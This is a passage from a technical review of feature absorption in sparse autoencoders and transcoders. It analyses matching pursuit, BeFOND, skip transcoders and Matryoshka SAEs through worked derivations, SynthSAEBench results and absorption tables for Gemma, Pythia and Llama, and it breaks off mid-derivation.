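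Columns shorter than length 1 don't make an inactive parent latent activate. In the earlier two-feature example, the merged column points along the sum of parent and child. If every column has length 0.9, the first step leaves 19% of that sum. This remainder still matches the merged column better than the parent's, so the encoder picks the merged latent again. An adaptive encoder then stops because of the repeat, while a fixed one increases the merged latent's value, and in both cases the parent's latent stays at zero.

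### Why the tree test gave the opposite result

There appears to be no replication of the Gemma comparison and no direct reply from Costa and colleagues. The closest thing to a reply is *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Chanin and Thomas Fel, a co-author of the original matching pursuit paper. It cites the Gemma comparison as part of the evidence that multi-step encoders have had "mixed results" on language models, but does not discuss why the tree test came out differently. The explanations below are hypotheses.

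The matching pursuit SAEs may have had plenty of steps on the tree but too few on Gemma, which would restore the incentive to merge a parent feature with its child. This could explain why they showed any absorption on Gemma, but not why they showed more than the BatchTopK SAEs, which had the same L0 and a similar incentive to merge.

Chanin suggests that the difference comes from matching pursuit's more expressive encoder, which may make absorption easier. A threshold-based encoder needs a separate exception for every child that silences the parent. If 1,000 different words are to silence the "starts with S" latent, its encoder row has to include a negative amount of each word's direction. Treating those directions as random gives a rough idea of the cost. The row would have a length of about 32, and an unrelated feature of strength 1 would typically shift the latent's score by

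$$\frac{\sqrt{1001}}{\sqrt{2304}} \approx 0.66$$

The parent contributes only 1, so this much interference would make the latent unreliable. With three exceptions, the typical shift would be only 0.04. Matching pursuit stores no exceptions, because subtracting a merged column also removes the parent direction. It could therefore absorb a parent into thousands of children without this interference. On the tree, no parent had more than three children, and the children's directions did not overlap with the parents', so a threshold-based encoder could easily store every exception.

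An expressive encoder can still produce good latents. Vafaii and colleagues tested another multi-step design, BeFOND, on the same layer of Gemma. It adjusts all its latents together over ten rounds, and latents with overlapping directions suppress one another. With about 524,000 latents, single-latent probes were 78.9% accurate for BeFOND and 77.4% for a Matryoshka SAE trained on the same number of tokens. But a second multi-step design, which learned its dictionary by a more conventional method, reached only 75.1%. The method for learning the dictionary may therefore matter as much as the encoder. These scores do not measure absorption directly.

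Overlap between features could also contribute. Parent features never overlapped with their children on the tree, but superposition makes some overlap likely in a language model. On artificial data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that more overlap helped matching pursuit SAEs reconstruct activations but made them worse at recovering the true features.

*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives another example of good reconstruction with a poor dictionary. Matching pursuit SAEs trained on artificial image and text data with known features explained at least 99% of the variance in every experiment. But their latents matched the true features with an accuracy of about 0.82 on one dataset and 0.29 on another, where images and text shared some feature directions exactly. Adding a training term that encouraged matching images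 and text to have similar codes raised the lower figure to 0.52. The experiments did not involve parent and child features, so they support the general concern about reconstruction but not a link to absorption.

Finally, the two tests measured different things. On the tree, Costa and colleagues compared the latents with known features. On Gemma, Chanin used the projection score that Karvonen and colleagues developed for one-pass encoders, and this score could overstate absorption in matching pursuit SAEs in several ways:

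- Late picks may overlap with the letter probe by chance, and the greater similarity between columns in matching pursuit dictionaries could make this more common.
- The score may mistake splitting for absorption. If matching pursuit spreads a letter over many latents that each improve the probe only a little, the score counts most of them as absorbers.
- Any dead latents among the controls could have lowered their absorption scores. The matching pursuit SAEs had none, even though Chanin trained them without the extra loss term that the Kempner Institute recommends for preventing them.

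Chanin considered whether matching pursuit might invalidate the absorption score but could not identify a problem. The poor probing results are also evidence against a purely technical explanation, because they do not depend on decoder columns or the absorption formula.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The easiest check requires no new training. Anyone could download the seven autoencoders and rescore them with a minimum cosine similarity, with full absorption, and against a random direction. If the matching pursuit SAEs still scored worst, a flaw in the score would be a much less likely explanation.

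Swapping encoders would help separate the encoder's effect on absorption from the dictionary's. Researchers could run matching pursuit on the BatchTopK dictionary and fit a threshold-based encoder to the matching pursuit dictionary. If the matching pursuit dictionary led to heavy absorption with both encoders, its merged columns would be the likely cause. If matching pursuit increased absorption even on the BatchTopK dictionary, the encoder would be at least partly responsible. In a related experiment cited by Vafaii and colleagues, Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced an SAE's encoder with a multi-step one but kept its dictionary. This did not close the gap in feature recovery, which suggests the dictionary was the main obstacle there.

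The other explanations are easier to test on the tree, where the true features are known and training is fast enough to repeat many times. Each one predicts a different result:

| Change to the tree test | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|
| Allow only one step per input | Absorption appears in twenty dimensions, so scarce steps are enough to cause it |
| Put the same features in fewer dimensions, with unlimited steps | Absorption appears without a shortage of steps, so overlap is enough to cause it |
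| Give each parent hundreds of children, with more features than dimensions | BatchTopK absorbs a smaller share of the children as their number grows, but matching pursuit does not |

Each experiment should also include a one-pass encoder that shares its weights with the decoder, the control that the original tree test lacked.

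## Sixteen thousand known features: what better reconstruction buys

On Gemma, matching pursuit SAEs gave the best reconstructions and the worst probing results, but nobody could compare their latents with the model's true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench to allow that comparison on artificial data with far more features than the tree of twenty concepts. The data exactly match the assumption that features are directions, so a design that fails on them is unlikely to work on a real model.

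### Generating the activations

The standard configuration has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Each feature's direction starts as a random unit vector, and a short optimisation then pushes the directions slightly apart. On average, a feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its most similar neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would reach that much overlap with about a billion features.

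The hierarchy consists of 128 trees, each with a root, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. Together they contain 10,880 features, and the other 5,504 belong to no tree. The program generates each activation in four steps:

1. It draws a random number for every feature, with mild correlations between features, and switches on those whose number exceeds a threshold. Common features have low thresholds.
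2. It switches off every feature whose parent is off, and all but one of any siblings that are on together.
3. It draws a strength for each remaining feature and scales a child's strength by its parent's.
4. It adds up the features' directions, weighted by their strengths, and then adds a constant offset.

An average activation contains 34 features. The recommended autoencoder has only 4,096 latents, because SAEs trained on language models presumably also have fewer latents than the model has features. With too few latents, some hedging can improve reconstruction, so the dictionary with the best reconstruction is not necessarily the most accurate one.

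### Two scores for recovery

The first score, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), measures whether the decoder columns point in the right directions. It pairs each latent with a different feature, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity, and takes the average:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{4096}\sum_{(i,j)} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

Here $w_j$ is a latent's decoder column, scaled to length one, and $d_i$ is the direction of the feature paired with it.

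The second score measures whether latents fire on the right inputs. It is the average F1 score of the latents, each treated as a detector for the feature closest to its column.

Suppose a parent is present on 25% of inputs and its child on 5%. A clean pair of latents scores 1 on both MCC and F1. Under full absorption, the parent's column still has a similarity of 1 with its feature, but the child's column has a similarity of only 0.71 with its own, so the MCC is 0.85. The parent's latent fires on 20 of every 25 inputs that contain the parent, so its recall is 0.8, its precision is 1, and its F1 is 0.89. The child's latent fires on exactly the right inputs, so the average F1 is 0.94.

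That average is fragile because the child's column is equally close to both features. If it were slightly closer to the parent, the latent would count as a second parent detector with a recall of 0.2. Its F1 would drop to 0.33 and the average to 0.61, even though the latents would fire on the same inputs.

### Five designs compared

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained ReLU (with an L1 penalty), JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds for each setting. Their matching pursuit encoder took a fixed number of steps on every input.

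The matching pursuit SAEs explained the most variance but had poor MCC and F1 scores. The Matryoshka SAEs had the best recovery but poor reconstruction. JumpReLU and BatchTopK performed about equally well. The same trade-off appeared on Gemma, but here the SAEs are compared with the true features, so a faulty probe or absorption formula cannot explain it. Nor can dead latents, because the matching pursuit SAEs had none.

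No design came close to perfect detection. The best F1, from a Matryoshka SAE, was about 0.88. Logistic regression probes trained with labels on the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974.

The two scores also respond differently to L0. In the 35 autoencoders that Chanin trained on this data for the benchmark audit, MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 and stayed level or rose gently as L0 increased. F1 fell steadily for every design except Matryoshka, whose F1 peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 30. At a high L0, more latents fire when their features are absent, which reduces precision even if the latents' columns point in the right directions.

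### How overlap can improve reconstruction

To vary superposition, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same number of features into spaces of 256 to 1,536 dimensions and trained every design at an L0 of 25. Features overlap more in fewer dimensions, and this overlap reduced the variance explained by every design except matching pursuit. Matching pursuit explained more variance as overlap increased, even though its MCC and F1 fell. They conclude that it overfits to superposition noise, meaning it uses chance overlaps between directions to reduce reconstruction error.

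A rough calculation shows how an encoder could reduce reconstruction error without identifying any more features. Suppose it has already subtracted the features it can represent, and treat the residual as a random direction. The encoder still picks the column that fits best. In 768 dimensions, the best of 4,096 random columns typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.13 with the residual, so subtracting that column's contribution removes about 1.7% of the squared error. In 256 dimensions, the similarity is about 0.22 and the reduction about 5%. Ten such picks would remove about 16% of the remaining squared error in 768 dimensions and 40% in 256.

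Each of these picks also activates a latent, which lowers precision if the latent's feature is absent. Training probably adjusts the columns to fit such leftovers better. A threshold-based encoder cannot pick latents to fit the leftovers, because it computes every score from the original activation.

A later version of the sweep suggests that the damage to the dictionary is small. Vafaii and colleagues trained the same five designs with three seeds each, on data where a child's strength did not depend on its parent's. The average MCC scores were:

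| Design | 1,536 dimensions | 768 | 384 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pursuit | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Matryoshka | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| JumpReLU | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| BatchTopK | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| ReLU with L1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

At 768 dimensions, matching pursuit scores below every design except ReLU. At 256 dimensions, it has the best score of the five, partly because about 1,200 of the JumpReLU latents were dead at that size. Matching pursuit's dictionary therefore degrades less under heavy overlap than most of the others. Its good reconstruction is still a poor indicator of feature recovery, because the variance it explains rises while its MCC falls slightly.

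### Recovery is not absorption

SynthSAEBench measures recovery, and neither of its scores measures absorption. Absorption lowers both, but so do hedging, badly set thresholds and chance firings.

One experiment used a deeper hierarchy, with two children per parent and six levels below each root, which placed 16,256 features in trees. At an L0 of 25, Matryoshka again had the best recovery, and matching pursuit had the best reconstruction but poor recovery, so the ranking is not specific to shallow trees. But the experiment also changed the number of children per parent and had no version without a hierarchy, so it does not show how much of the lost recovery is due to the parent-child structure.

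Recall is the most relevant measure. But it rose with L0, as it did on Gemma, so low recall can just mean that the encoder activates too few latents.

Averaging recall across latents further hides absorption. Chanin assumes that an SAE with 4,096 latents learns roughly the 4,096 most common features. Given the layout of the trees, 2,688 of those features are parents, but only 992 have children that are also among the 4,096. Absorption, as Chanin and colleagues define it, requires a latent for the child, so it could directly affect the recall of only about a quarter of the latents.

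MCC can at least rule out complete absorption. If every latent below a root fully absorbed all of its ancestors, and all features were equally strong, each of those latents' columns would have a similarity of 0.71, 0.58 or 0.50 with its own feature, depending on its level. The average over the 4,096 latents would be about 0.58. Matching pursuit's score of 0.71 is too high for complete absorption but is consistent with considerable partial absorption. The ReLU score of 0.60 is close to the predicted average, although other faults could produce the same score.

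A direct test would take inputs with similar numbers of active features and compare a parent latent's recall when one of its children is present with its recall when none is. Absorption would lower recall only when a child is present, and the child's decoder column would contain the parent's direction. SynthSAEBench already provides the features and firings needed for this test.

### The case for a better encoder

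O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that a simple encoder is a handicap, although these results might suggest that it protects the dictionary. They study the amortisation gap, the difference between the latent values an encoder computes in one pass and the best sparse values that a separate search could find for each input.

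Their theorem states that a linear map followed by ReLU cannot recover every sparse combination of features when there are more features than dimensions, even if the activations contain enough information to do so. Three features in a plane illustrate the proof. Suppose up to two can be present at once, and the first latent must always output the strength of the first feature. Adding the second feature must not change that output, so the latent's encoder row must be perpendicular to the second feature's direction. For the same reason, it must be perpendicular to the third feature's direction. If those two directions differ, only the zero vector is perpendicular to both, and a latent whose encoder row is all zeros never fires.

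The theorem concerns exact recovery of every possible combination. O'Neill and colleagues point out that it does not conflict with earlier proofs that a one-pass encoder can succeed on most inputs from a particular distribution. For example, the probes on SynthSAEBench are also linear, with a single cut-off, and they reach an F1 of 0.974. A linear encoder could therefore detect features much better than the SAEs do on this data, so most of their shortfall in detection must come from the weights that training finds. The probes only decide whether a feature is present, which is easier than recovering its exact strength.

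O'Neill and colleagues found that better encoders helped in tests with 16 features in 8 dimensions and three active at a time. When both were trained on the true latent values, an encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 units achieved a correlation about 0.1 higher than a linear encoder. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding, which adjusts the latent values separately for each input, beat the linear encoder by more than 10%. However, the features had no hierarchy, so there were no parent features that could be absorbed.

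The results on GPT-2 Small were mixed. O'Neill and colleagues had one copy of GPT-4o describe each latent and another use the description to predict where the latent would fire. The encoder with a hidden layer had a median F1 of 0.83, while the linear and iterative encoders both scored around 0.6. They attribute the iterative encoder's score to poor training. The descriptions came from each latent's strongest activations, so a high score is not evidence against absorption.

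*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) found that the amortisation gap persisted across training set sizes and sparsity levels. Replacing only the encoder did not close the gap, so the dictionary also has to improve.

### Iterative inference without greedy picks

Matching pursuit is only one way to search for better latent values. It commits to each pick, and later steps can add to a latent's value but rarely reduce it. BeFOND, the multi-step design by Vafaii and colleagues, keeps revising all of its latents together. Each latent is either on or off, and the encoder estimates the probability $r_i$ that latent $i$ is on. Leaving out a term that pulls this probability back toward its usual level, the evidence for latent $i$ is

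$$w_i \cdot a - \tfrac{1}{2}\|w_i\|^2 - \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, r_j$$

The last term reduces the evidence for a latent when others with overlapping columns already account for the same part of the activation.

Vafaii and colleagues illustrate this with rain, which wets both a lawn and a roof, and a sprinkler, which wets only the lawn. Finding that the roof is wet lowers the true probability that the sprinkler was on from 0.29 to 0.03. BeFOND's estimate falls from 0.23 to 0.02, but the best encoder using one linear score per latent lowers its estimate only from 0.14 to 0.06. They prove that no such encoder can compute the exact probability for a feature whose direction partly overlaps another's. The result covers ReLU, JumpReLU and BatchTopK with a fixed threshold, but not TopK.

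In the superposition sweep, BeFOND had the highest MCC at every size, scoring 0.81 at 1,536 and 768 dimensions and 0.80 at 384, with no dead latents. In a separate experiment at 256 dimensions, removing the interactions between latents reduced MCC from 0.69 to 0.28. Iterative inference can therefore recover features well when they overlap heavily.

Avoiding greedy picks does not guarantee good feature recovery, though. The second multi-step design that Vafaii and colleagues tested on Gemma learns its dictionary with Adam, a standard training algorithm. In the sweep, it equalled matching pursuit at 768 dimensions, with an MCC of 0.71, but fell to 0.47 at 256 dimensions, where about 1,650 of its latents were dead.

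The learning rule seems to account for much of the difference. BeFOND scales each dictionary update to compensate for how rarely a feature appears. With 16,384 latents, it reached an MCC of 0.50 after 1,000 updates. A variant with the same kind of inference but ordinary gradient updates was still below 0.50 after 100,000. The researchers tuned the two versions separately, so the learning rule may not explain the whole gap.

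Evidence from language models also suggests that better inference alone has limited value. Vafaii and colleagues summarise experiments from *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders* (Sun, Wang and Hu, 2026), in which extra rounds of a non-greedy method improved the reconstruction of BatchTopK SAEs but barely changed their probing scores. Replacing the encoder made feature splitting worse in a TopK SAE on Gemma. On Pythia-160m, however, iterative inference made it easier to target individual concepts. Sun, Wang and Hu also describe trade-offs between absorption, splitting and dead latents, so a method that reduces one fault may increase another.

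Vafaii and colleagues did not measure absorption in BeFOND, but the two-feature example shows that its encoder can produce it. Let the parent's column be $f_1$ and the child's column be the merged direction $f_1 + f_2$. On the input $f_1 + f_2$, the evidence for the merged latent is $2 - 1 - r_{\text{parent}}$, which is never negative. The evidence for the parent's latent is $1 - \tfrac{1}{2} - r_{\text{merged}}$, which falls to $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ once the merged latent is on. The parent's latent then switches off, and the merged latent alone reconstructs the input perfectly.

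The same mechanism that correctly rules out the sprinkler therefore keeps a parent inactive when its direction is already in the child's column. Levine's proof that merging is optimal for two features assumes the best possible sparse code for every input. Closing the amortisation gap would bring an SAE closer to that assumption, so more accurate inference could even strengthen the incentive for absorption.

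## Transcoders and skip transcoders on the first-letter test

A transcoder keeps the standard encoder but uses it to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) developed the design for tracing circuits in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. An SAE latent before an MLP affects a latent after it through many neurons, and the effect changes with every input. With a transcoder in place of the MLP, one latent's direct effect on a later one is its value multiplied by a fixed number, the dot product of its decoder column with the later latent's encoder row. The design was not meant to reduce absorption, which Chanin and colleagues had not yet named.

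### Three objectives

Let $x$ be the MLP's input, $y$ its output and $f$ the latent values. The three designs differ in what the encoder reads and in the error that training minimises:

| Design | Encoder reads | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | $a$ | $\lVert a - W_{\text{dec}} f(a) - b_{\text{dec}} \rVert^2$ |
| Transcoder | $x$ | $\lVert y - W_{\text{dec}} f(x) - b_{\text{dec}} \rVert^2$ |
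| Skip transcoder | $x$ | $\lVert y - W_{\text{dec}} f(x) - W_{\text{skip}}\,x - b_{\text{dec}} \rVert^2$ |

Transcoders enforce sparsity the same way SAEs do. Dunefsky and colleagues used ReLU with an L1 penalty, and later transcoders use TopK or JumpReLU. The matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ acts on every input and does not count towards L0. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe *Gemma Scope 2*, a collection of SAEs and transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models, and explain that MLPs behave partly like linear maps. The skip path can model the linear part, leaving the latents to model the rest.

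### Merging on the output side

The two-feature proof carries over to a transcoder with hardly any changes. The input is again $d_1$ when the parent appears alone and $d_1 + d_2$ when the child is there too. Suppose the MLP writes $u_1$ for the parent and $u_2$ for the child, so that its output is $u_1$ or $u_1 + u_2$. With $\delta$ as the amount of absorption, the weights are:

| Latent | Encoder row | Decoder column in an SAE | Decoder column in a transcoder |
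|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's latent | $d_1 - \delta d_2$ | $d_1$ | $u_1$ |
| Child's latent | $d_2$ | $d_2 + \delta d_1$ | $u_2 + \delta u_1$ |

The encoder reads the same input as before, so the latents take the same values. On an input with both features, the output is

$$(1-\delta)\,u_1 + (u_2 + \delta u_1) = u_1 + u_2$$

The prediction is exact for every $\delta$, and the L1 penalty falls as $\delta$ rises, as in an SAE. Under TopK, full absorption frees one of the $k$ slots.

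Fixing the decoder columns at unit length does not remove the incentive either. The penalty on an input with both features is then $\lVert u_1 \rVert + \lVert u_2 \rVert$ without absorption and $\lVert u_1 + u_2 \rVert$ with full absorption, which is smaller unless the MLP writes both features in exactly the same direction.

The argument also applies to cross-layer transcoders, which *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes. Each latent reads the MLP input at one layer and has a separate decoder column for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The child's latent can include the parent's contribution in each of those columns, so merging still requires only one inactive latent. If latents in different layers share the same budget, absorption in one layer can free a slot for a latent in another.

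### When the layer changes the answer

So far the MLP has written $u_1$ whenever the parent was present. A real MLP might do something else, and then the best transcoder looks different. The cases below are deductions from the objective, and there appears to be no experiment that separates them:

| What the MLP does | Output, parent only | Output, both | Fewest latents that give an exact prediction |
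|---|---|---|---|
| Writes one direction for each | $u_1$ | $u_1 + u_2$ | Parent's latent, silent when the child is present, and a merged child's latent |
| Ignores the parent | 0 | $u_2$ | Child's latent only |
| Treats the child as a unit | $u_1$ | $w$ | One latent for each output, never active together |
| Handles the parent linearly, with a skip path | $u_1$ | $u_1 + u_2$ | Child's latent only |

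If the MLP doesn't use the parent feature, a latent for it won't help the transcoder predict the MLP's output. An MLP might add facts about particular words without using their first letters. An SAE trained on the MLP's input would still have to represent the first letter, so this is a real effect of changing the target from the MLP's input to its output.

In the third case, the MLP's output for "short" is $w$, which is unrelated to its usual output for S words. A parent's latent that stays off for "short" then describes the computation correctly. But a probe on the MLP's input would still detect the S, so the inactive latent would look like absorption to anyone who judged it as a detector of S words.

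In the last case, the skip path can write $u_1$ on every input that contains the parent, without using any latents. Merging then becomes harmful, because a child's column that also contained $u_1$ would write it twice. But the skip path is a single matrix and cannot do this for every feature. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, so the matrix's outputs for 2,304 independent directions determine its output for every other input. With more features than dimensions, the matrix cannot give each feature an independently chosen output, and latents have to supply what is missing. If the skip path writes only part of $u_1$, the remainder can still merge with the child.

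No general "starts with S" latent fires on "short" in any of the four cases. A transcoder could avoid absorption in the strict sense and still be useless for detecting first letters.

### Scores from three language models

The only published absorption scores for transcoders appear to be those of Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*. They trained SAEs, transcoders and skip transcoders with TopK encoders and scored them with the 2024 release of SAEBench. On Gemma 2 2B, they compared SAEs with skip transcoders at four layers. All figures are percentages:

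| Layer | Variance explained, SAE | Variance explained, skip transcoder | Absorption, SAE | Absorption, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.5 | 67.1 | 36.3 ± 20.2 | 28.6 ± 13.3 |
| 14 | 17.0 | 72.4 | 33.1 ± 19.4 | 25.0 ± 18.4 |
| 18 | 20.9 | 81.7 | 26.3 ± 23.7 | 53.3 ± 19.6 |
| 22 | 21.6 | 73.2 | 24.4 ± 22.0 | 18.8 ± 29.5 |
| Average | 19.0 | 73.6 | 30.0 | 31.4 |

The skip transcoder has the lower score at three layers, but its much higher score at layer 18 cancels the advantage. The spreads probably show variation between letters, as *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains for the same SAEBench output. If so, dividing them by $\sqrt{26}$ gives a rough standard error for each score. The gaps at layers 10, 14 and 22 are then less than two standard errors, while the gap at layer 18 is more than four, so only the skip transcoder's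 worse result at layer 18 stands out from the noise. This calculation leaves out variation between training runs.

The Gemma SAEs are also a weak baseline. They explained about a fifth of the variance in the MLP's output, although inserting them into the model raised its prediction loss by only 1 to 2%. The SAEs for Pythia-160m and Llama 3.2 1B came much closer to the skip transcoders in reconstruction, which makes their absorption scores easier to compare:

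| Layer | Pythia, SAE | Pythia, transcoder | Pythia, skip transcoder | Llama, SAE | Llama, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.5 | 54.1 | 60.3 | 80.7 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 14.5 | 47.4 | 33.5 | 30.2 | 42.3 |
| 4 | 19.3 | 62.2 | 40.5 | 46.7 | 60.7 |
| 6 | 8.2 | 15.6 | 31.3 | 82.6 | 36.0 |
| 8 | 18.1 | 82.9 | 45.1 | 66.1 | 75.1 |
| 10 | 36.4 | 30.5 | 33.9 | 44.7 | 52.3 |
| 12 | – | – | – | 9.4 | 45.4 |
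| 14 | – | – | – | 0.1 | 52.0 |
| Average | 32.0 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 45.1 | 46.1 |

Across the three models, the SAE absorbed less than the skip transcoder at 11 of 18 layers. The skip transcoder's absorption score averaged 3.7 points higher, with a standard error of about 7, so the data show no advantage for either design.

The first layer strongly affects that average. Dunefsky and colleagues note that Pythia models run attention and the MLP in parallel, so the first MLP receives only the embedding of the current token. Its output is the same every time a given token appears, so latents for single tokens can reconstruct it very well. This may be why the SAE there explains 99.4% of the variance and has an absorption score of 95.5%. Without the first layers of Pythia and Llama, the skip transcoder's score is 11 points higher, with a standard error of about 6. This hints that skip transcoders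 absorb more, but it depends on leaving out layers after seeing the results.

Some individual scores are hard to believe. On Llama, the SAE's score falls from 82.6% at layer 6 to 0.1% at layer 14. A score near zero could mean that the letter latents work almost perfectly, or that the MLP's output at that layer contains little information about spelling.

Paulo and colleagues tested transcoders both with and without a skip path only on Pythia. Adding the path lowered absorption at layers 2, 4 and 8 and raised it at layers 0, 6 and 10. If the path were representing linear parent features in place of the latents, absorption should fall most where the path improves reconstruction most. At layer 4, the path raised the variance explained by 13 points and absorption fell by 22 points, but at layer 6, it raised the variance explained by 9 points and absorption doubled.

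The paper is inconsistent about these results. It lists absorption in its introduction among the things transcoders improve, but in its results section it calls the two designs similar and the scores noisy. It concludes in its discussion that a new training objective cannot fix absorption, and adds in the appendix that nobody should expect transcoders to do better on this test. The tables and the merging argument both support the later statements.

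### The same target, read from different places

Paulo and colleagues trained their SAEs on MLP outputs, so their SAEs and transcoders had the same target and differed in what the encoder read. This comparison is fair for choosing between two tools for describing an MLP's output, but it does not isolate the effect of changing the target from a layer's input to its output. For example, if an MLP ignored first letters, neither design would need a letter latent.

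Dunefsky and colleagues compared a transcoder for layer 15 of Pythia-410M with an SAE trained on the same MLP's inputs, so both encoders read the same activations. Without knowing which design each latent came from, they judged 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 SAE latents to be interpretable. They also noted that 16 of the SAE latents, but only 6 of the transcoder latents, seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context. In the first-letter test, latents of this kind absorb the first-letter features. The transcoder may therefore have had fewer latents that could absorb them, but the sample was small and they did not measure absorption.

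The encoder's position can also raise or lower sparse probing scores. An MLP's input contains what all the earlier layers have written, so a transcoder's encoder has access to concepts that the MLP leaves out of its output, but it will learn to use them only if they help predict that output. An SAE on the output can use the results of the MLP's nonlinear computation. If the MLP detects a combination of two input features and writes a new direction for it, the SAE only needs to detect that direction, while the transcoder has to detect the combination from the MLP's input with one linear score and a cut-off.

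The probing results are also mixed. On Gemma, the SAE's accuracy was higher by 0.9, 4.0 and 3.7 points at layers 10, 14 and 18. On Pythia, the skip transcoder was more accurate at five of six layers and averaged 70.0% against 67.1%. On Llama, the more accurate design varied by layer. Many of these gaps are small for this test. In the SAEBench audit, Chanin found that a difference between two single runs had to exceed 3.5 points to be reliable for probes with one latent, or 1.2 points for probes with five.

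Probing would probably miss much of the absorption anyway. In Karvonen and colleagues' version of the test, the probe predicts something like a text's topic or language from each latent's average value over the whole text. If a latent doesn't activate on one word, its average over up to 128 tokens barely changes.

There is some evidence that transcoder encoders are worse at finding features than SAE encoders. On artificial data with 1,000 known features, Tang and colleagues counted a feature as recovered if at least one encoder row had a similarity above 0.95 with the feature's direction. A TopK SAE recovered 84.9% of the features and a transcoder recovered 23.6%. The test measures general recovery, so it doesn't show whether the transcoder's errors included absorption.

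### Clearer latents with the same gaps

Paulo and colleagues' main result is that transcoder latents are easier to interpret than SAE latents. They used the same kind of automated test as O'Neill and colleagues, in which a language model uses a written description of a latent to predict when it fires. Transcoders could score higher on this test without reducing absorption, because the test rarely includes the words that a latent misses.

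Suppose that one token in ten starts with S and that the "starts with S" latent misses 10% of them. The missed words are then about 1.1% of the tokens on which the latent is inactive. A test that samples ten of these inactive tokens at random would include a missed word only about one time in ten. The description "words that start with S" would therefore score almost as well as it would for a latent that missed none of these words. The "short" latent would also score well, since its description is simple and nearly always right.

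Absorption might even raise the average interpretability score, because it favours narrow latents that are easy to describe. McDougall and colleagues found that latents that fire less often tend to be more interpretable. Paulo and colleagues report that transcoders have more rarely active latents than SAEs and fewer that fire very often. Transcoders may therefore be more interpretable partly because their latents fire less often, which is little evidence of whether their general latents have gaps.

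### Checking latents against neurons

Shi and colleagues point out that absorption tests compare latents with the direction of a trained probe instead of with the model's own units. Transcoder latents can be compared directly with the model's MLP neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open-source transcoders and found many "neuron features", which are latents whose encoder row and decoder column both closely match the corresponding weights of a single MLP neuron. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, neuron features account for more than half of all latent activations.

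A neuron's own activity could therefore replace the probe. A token would be a candidate for absorption if the neuron is strongly active on it, the neuron's matching latent is inactive, and another latent writes the neuron's output direction. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, matching latents typically fired about a third as often as their neurons. Absorption could explain part of that gap, but so could a higher activation threshold for the latents, or feature splitting, since some neurons have several matching latents.

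Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that a neuron's activation predicts very well whether its latent fires, with a median AUC of at least 0.977. The AUC is the probability that the neuron is more active on a random token where the latent fires than on a random token where the latent is silent. Absorption hardly changes this number. If a latent fired on one token in 1,000 and wrongly missed another one in 1,000, the misses would be about 0.1% of the silent tokens and could lower the AUC by no more than about 0.001.

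Their other experiments suggest that transcoders have many narrow latents that could absorb a general one. They tested 1,500 two-word phrases. For 75.6% of them, the probe-selected transcoder latent responded to the phrase in the text that activated it most, while the selected neurons almost never did. Yet probes on the neurons had an average AUC of 0.988, so a high probing score does not show that a unit represents the concept. On a broader set of 113 probing tasks, neurons matched or beat all eight transcoders tested.

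Researchers could run a better-controlled absorption test with the existing Gemma Scope 2 weights. For four layers of each Gemma 3 model, the collection includes SAEs on MLP outputs and transcoders with and without skip paths, at matching widths and L0 targets. It also includes repeated training runs for one setting. The technical report evaluates reconstruction, firing frequency, interpretability and the effect of skip paths, but not absorption. The collection was trained with the Matryoshka method, which is meant to reduce absorption, so any differences between the designs could be smaller.

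Isolating the effect of the target would also require SAEs trained on MLP inputs, which the collection lacks. A fair measure would use one letter probe on the MLP's input and count how often each design's letter latents fail to activate on words where the probe detects the letter. This count would depend only on latent values, so the decoders' different targets would not affect it.

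## Matryoshka and other autoencoders trained for hierarchy

Some SAE designs keep the threshold-based encoder and the usual training target but reduce the incentive to merge features, by training the general latents to reconstruct the activation without the specific ones. The best known of these, the Matryoshka SAE, has sharply reduced first-letter absorption on Gemma 2 2B, though it tends to mix specific features into the latents for more general ones.

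### One loss for each portion

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and choose several sizes $m$, the largest being the whole dictionary. The encoder computes all the latent values once. The decoder then rebuilds the activation once for each size, using only the first $m$ latents, and training minimises the sum of the losses:

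$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \left( \|a - \hat{a}_m\|_2^2 + \lambda S_m \right)$$

Here $\hat{a}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $S_m$ is the sparsity penalty on them. TopK and BatchTopK omit this penalty.

The parent and child from the two-feature proof show what this changes. Let the first portion contain only the parent's latent, let the full dictionary contain both latents, and let $S_m$ count active latents. The clean and absorbed dictionaries differ only on inputs that contain the child, where the activation is $f_1 + f_2$:

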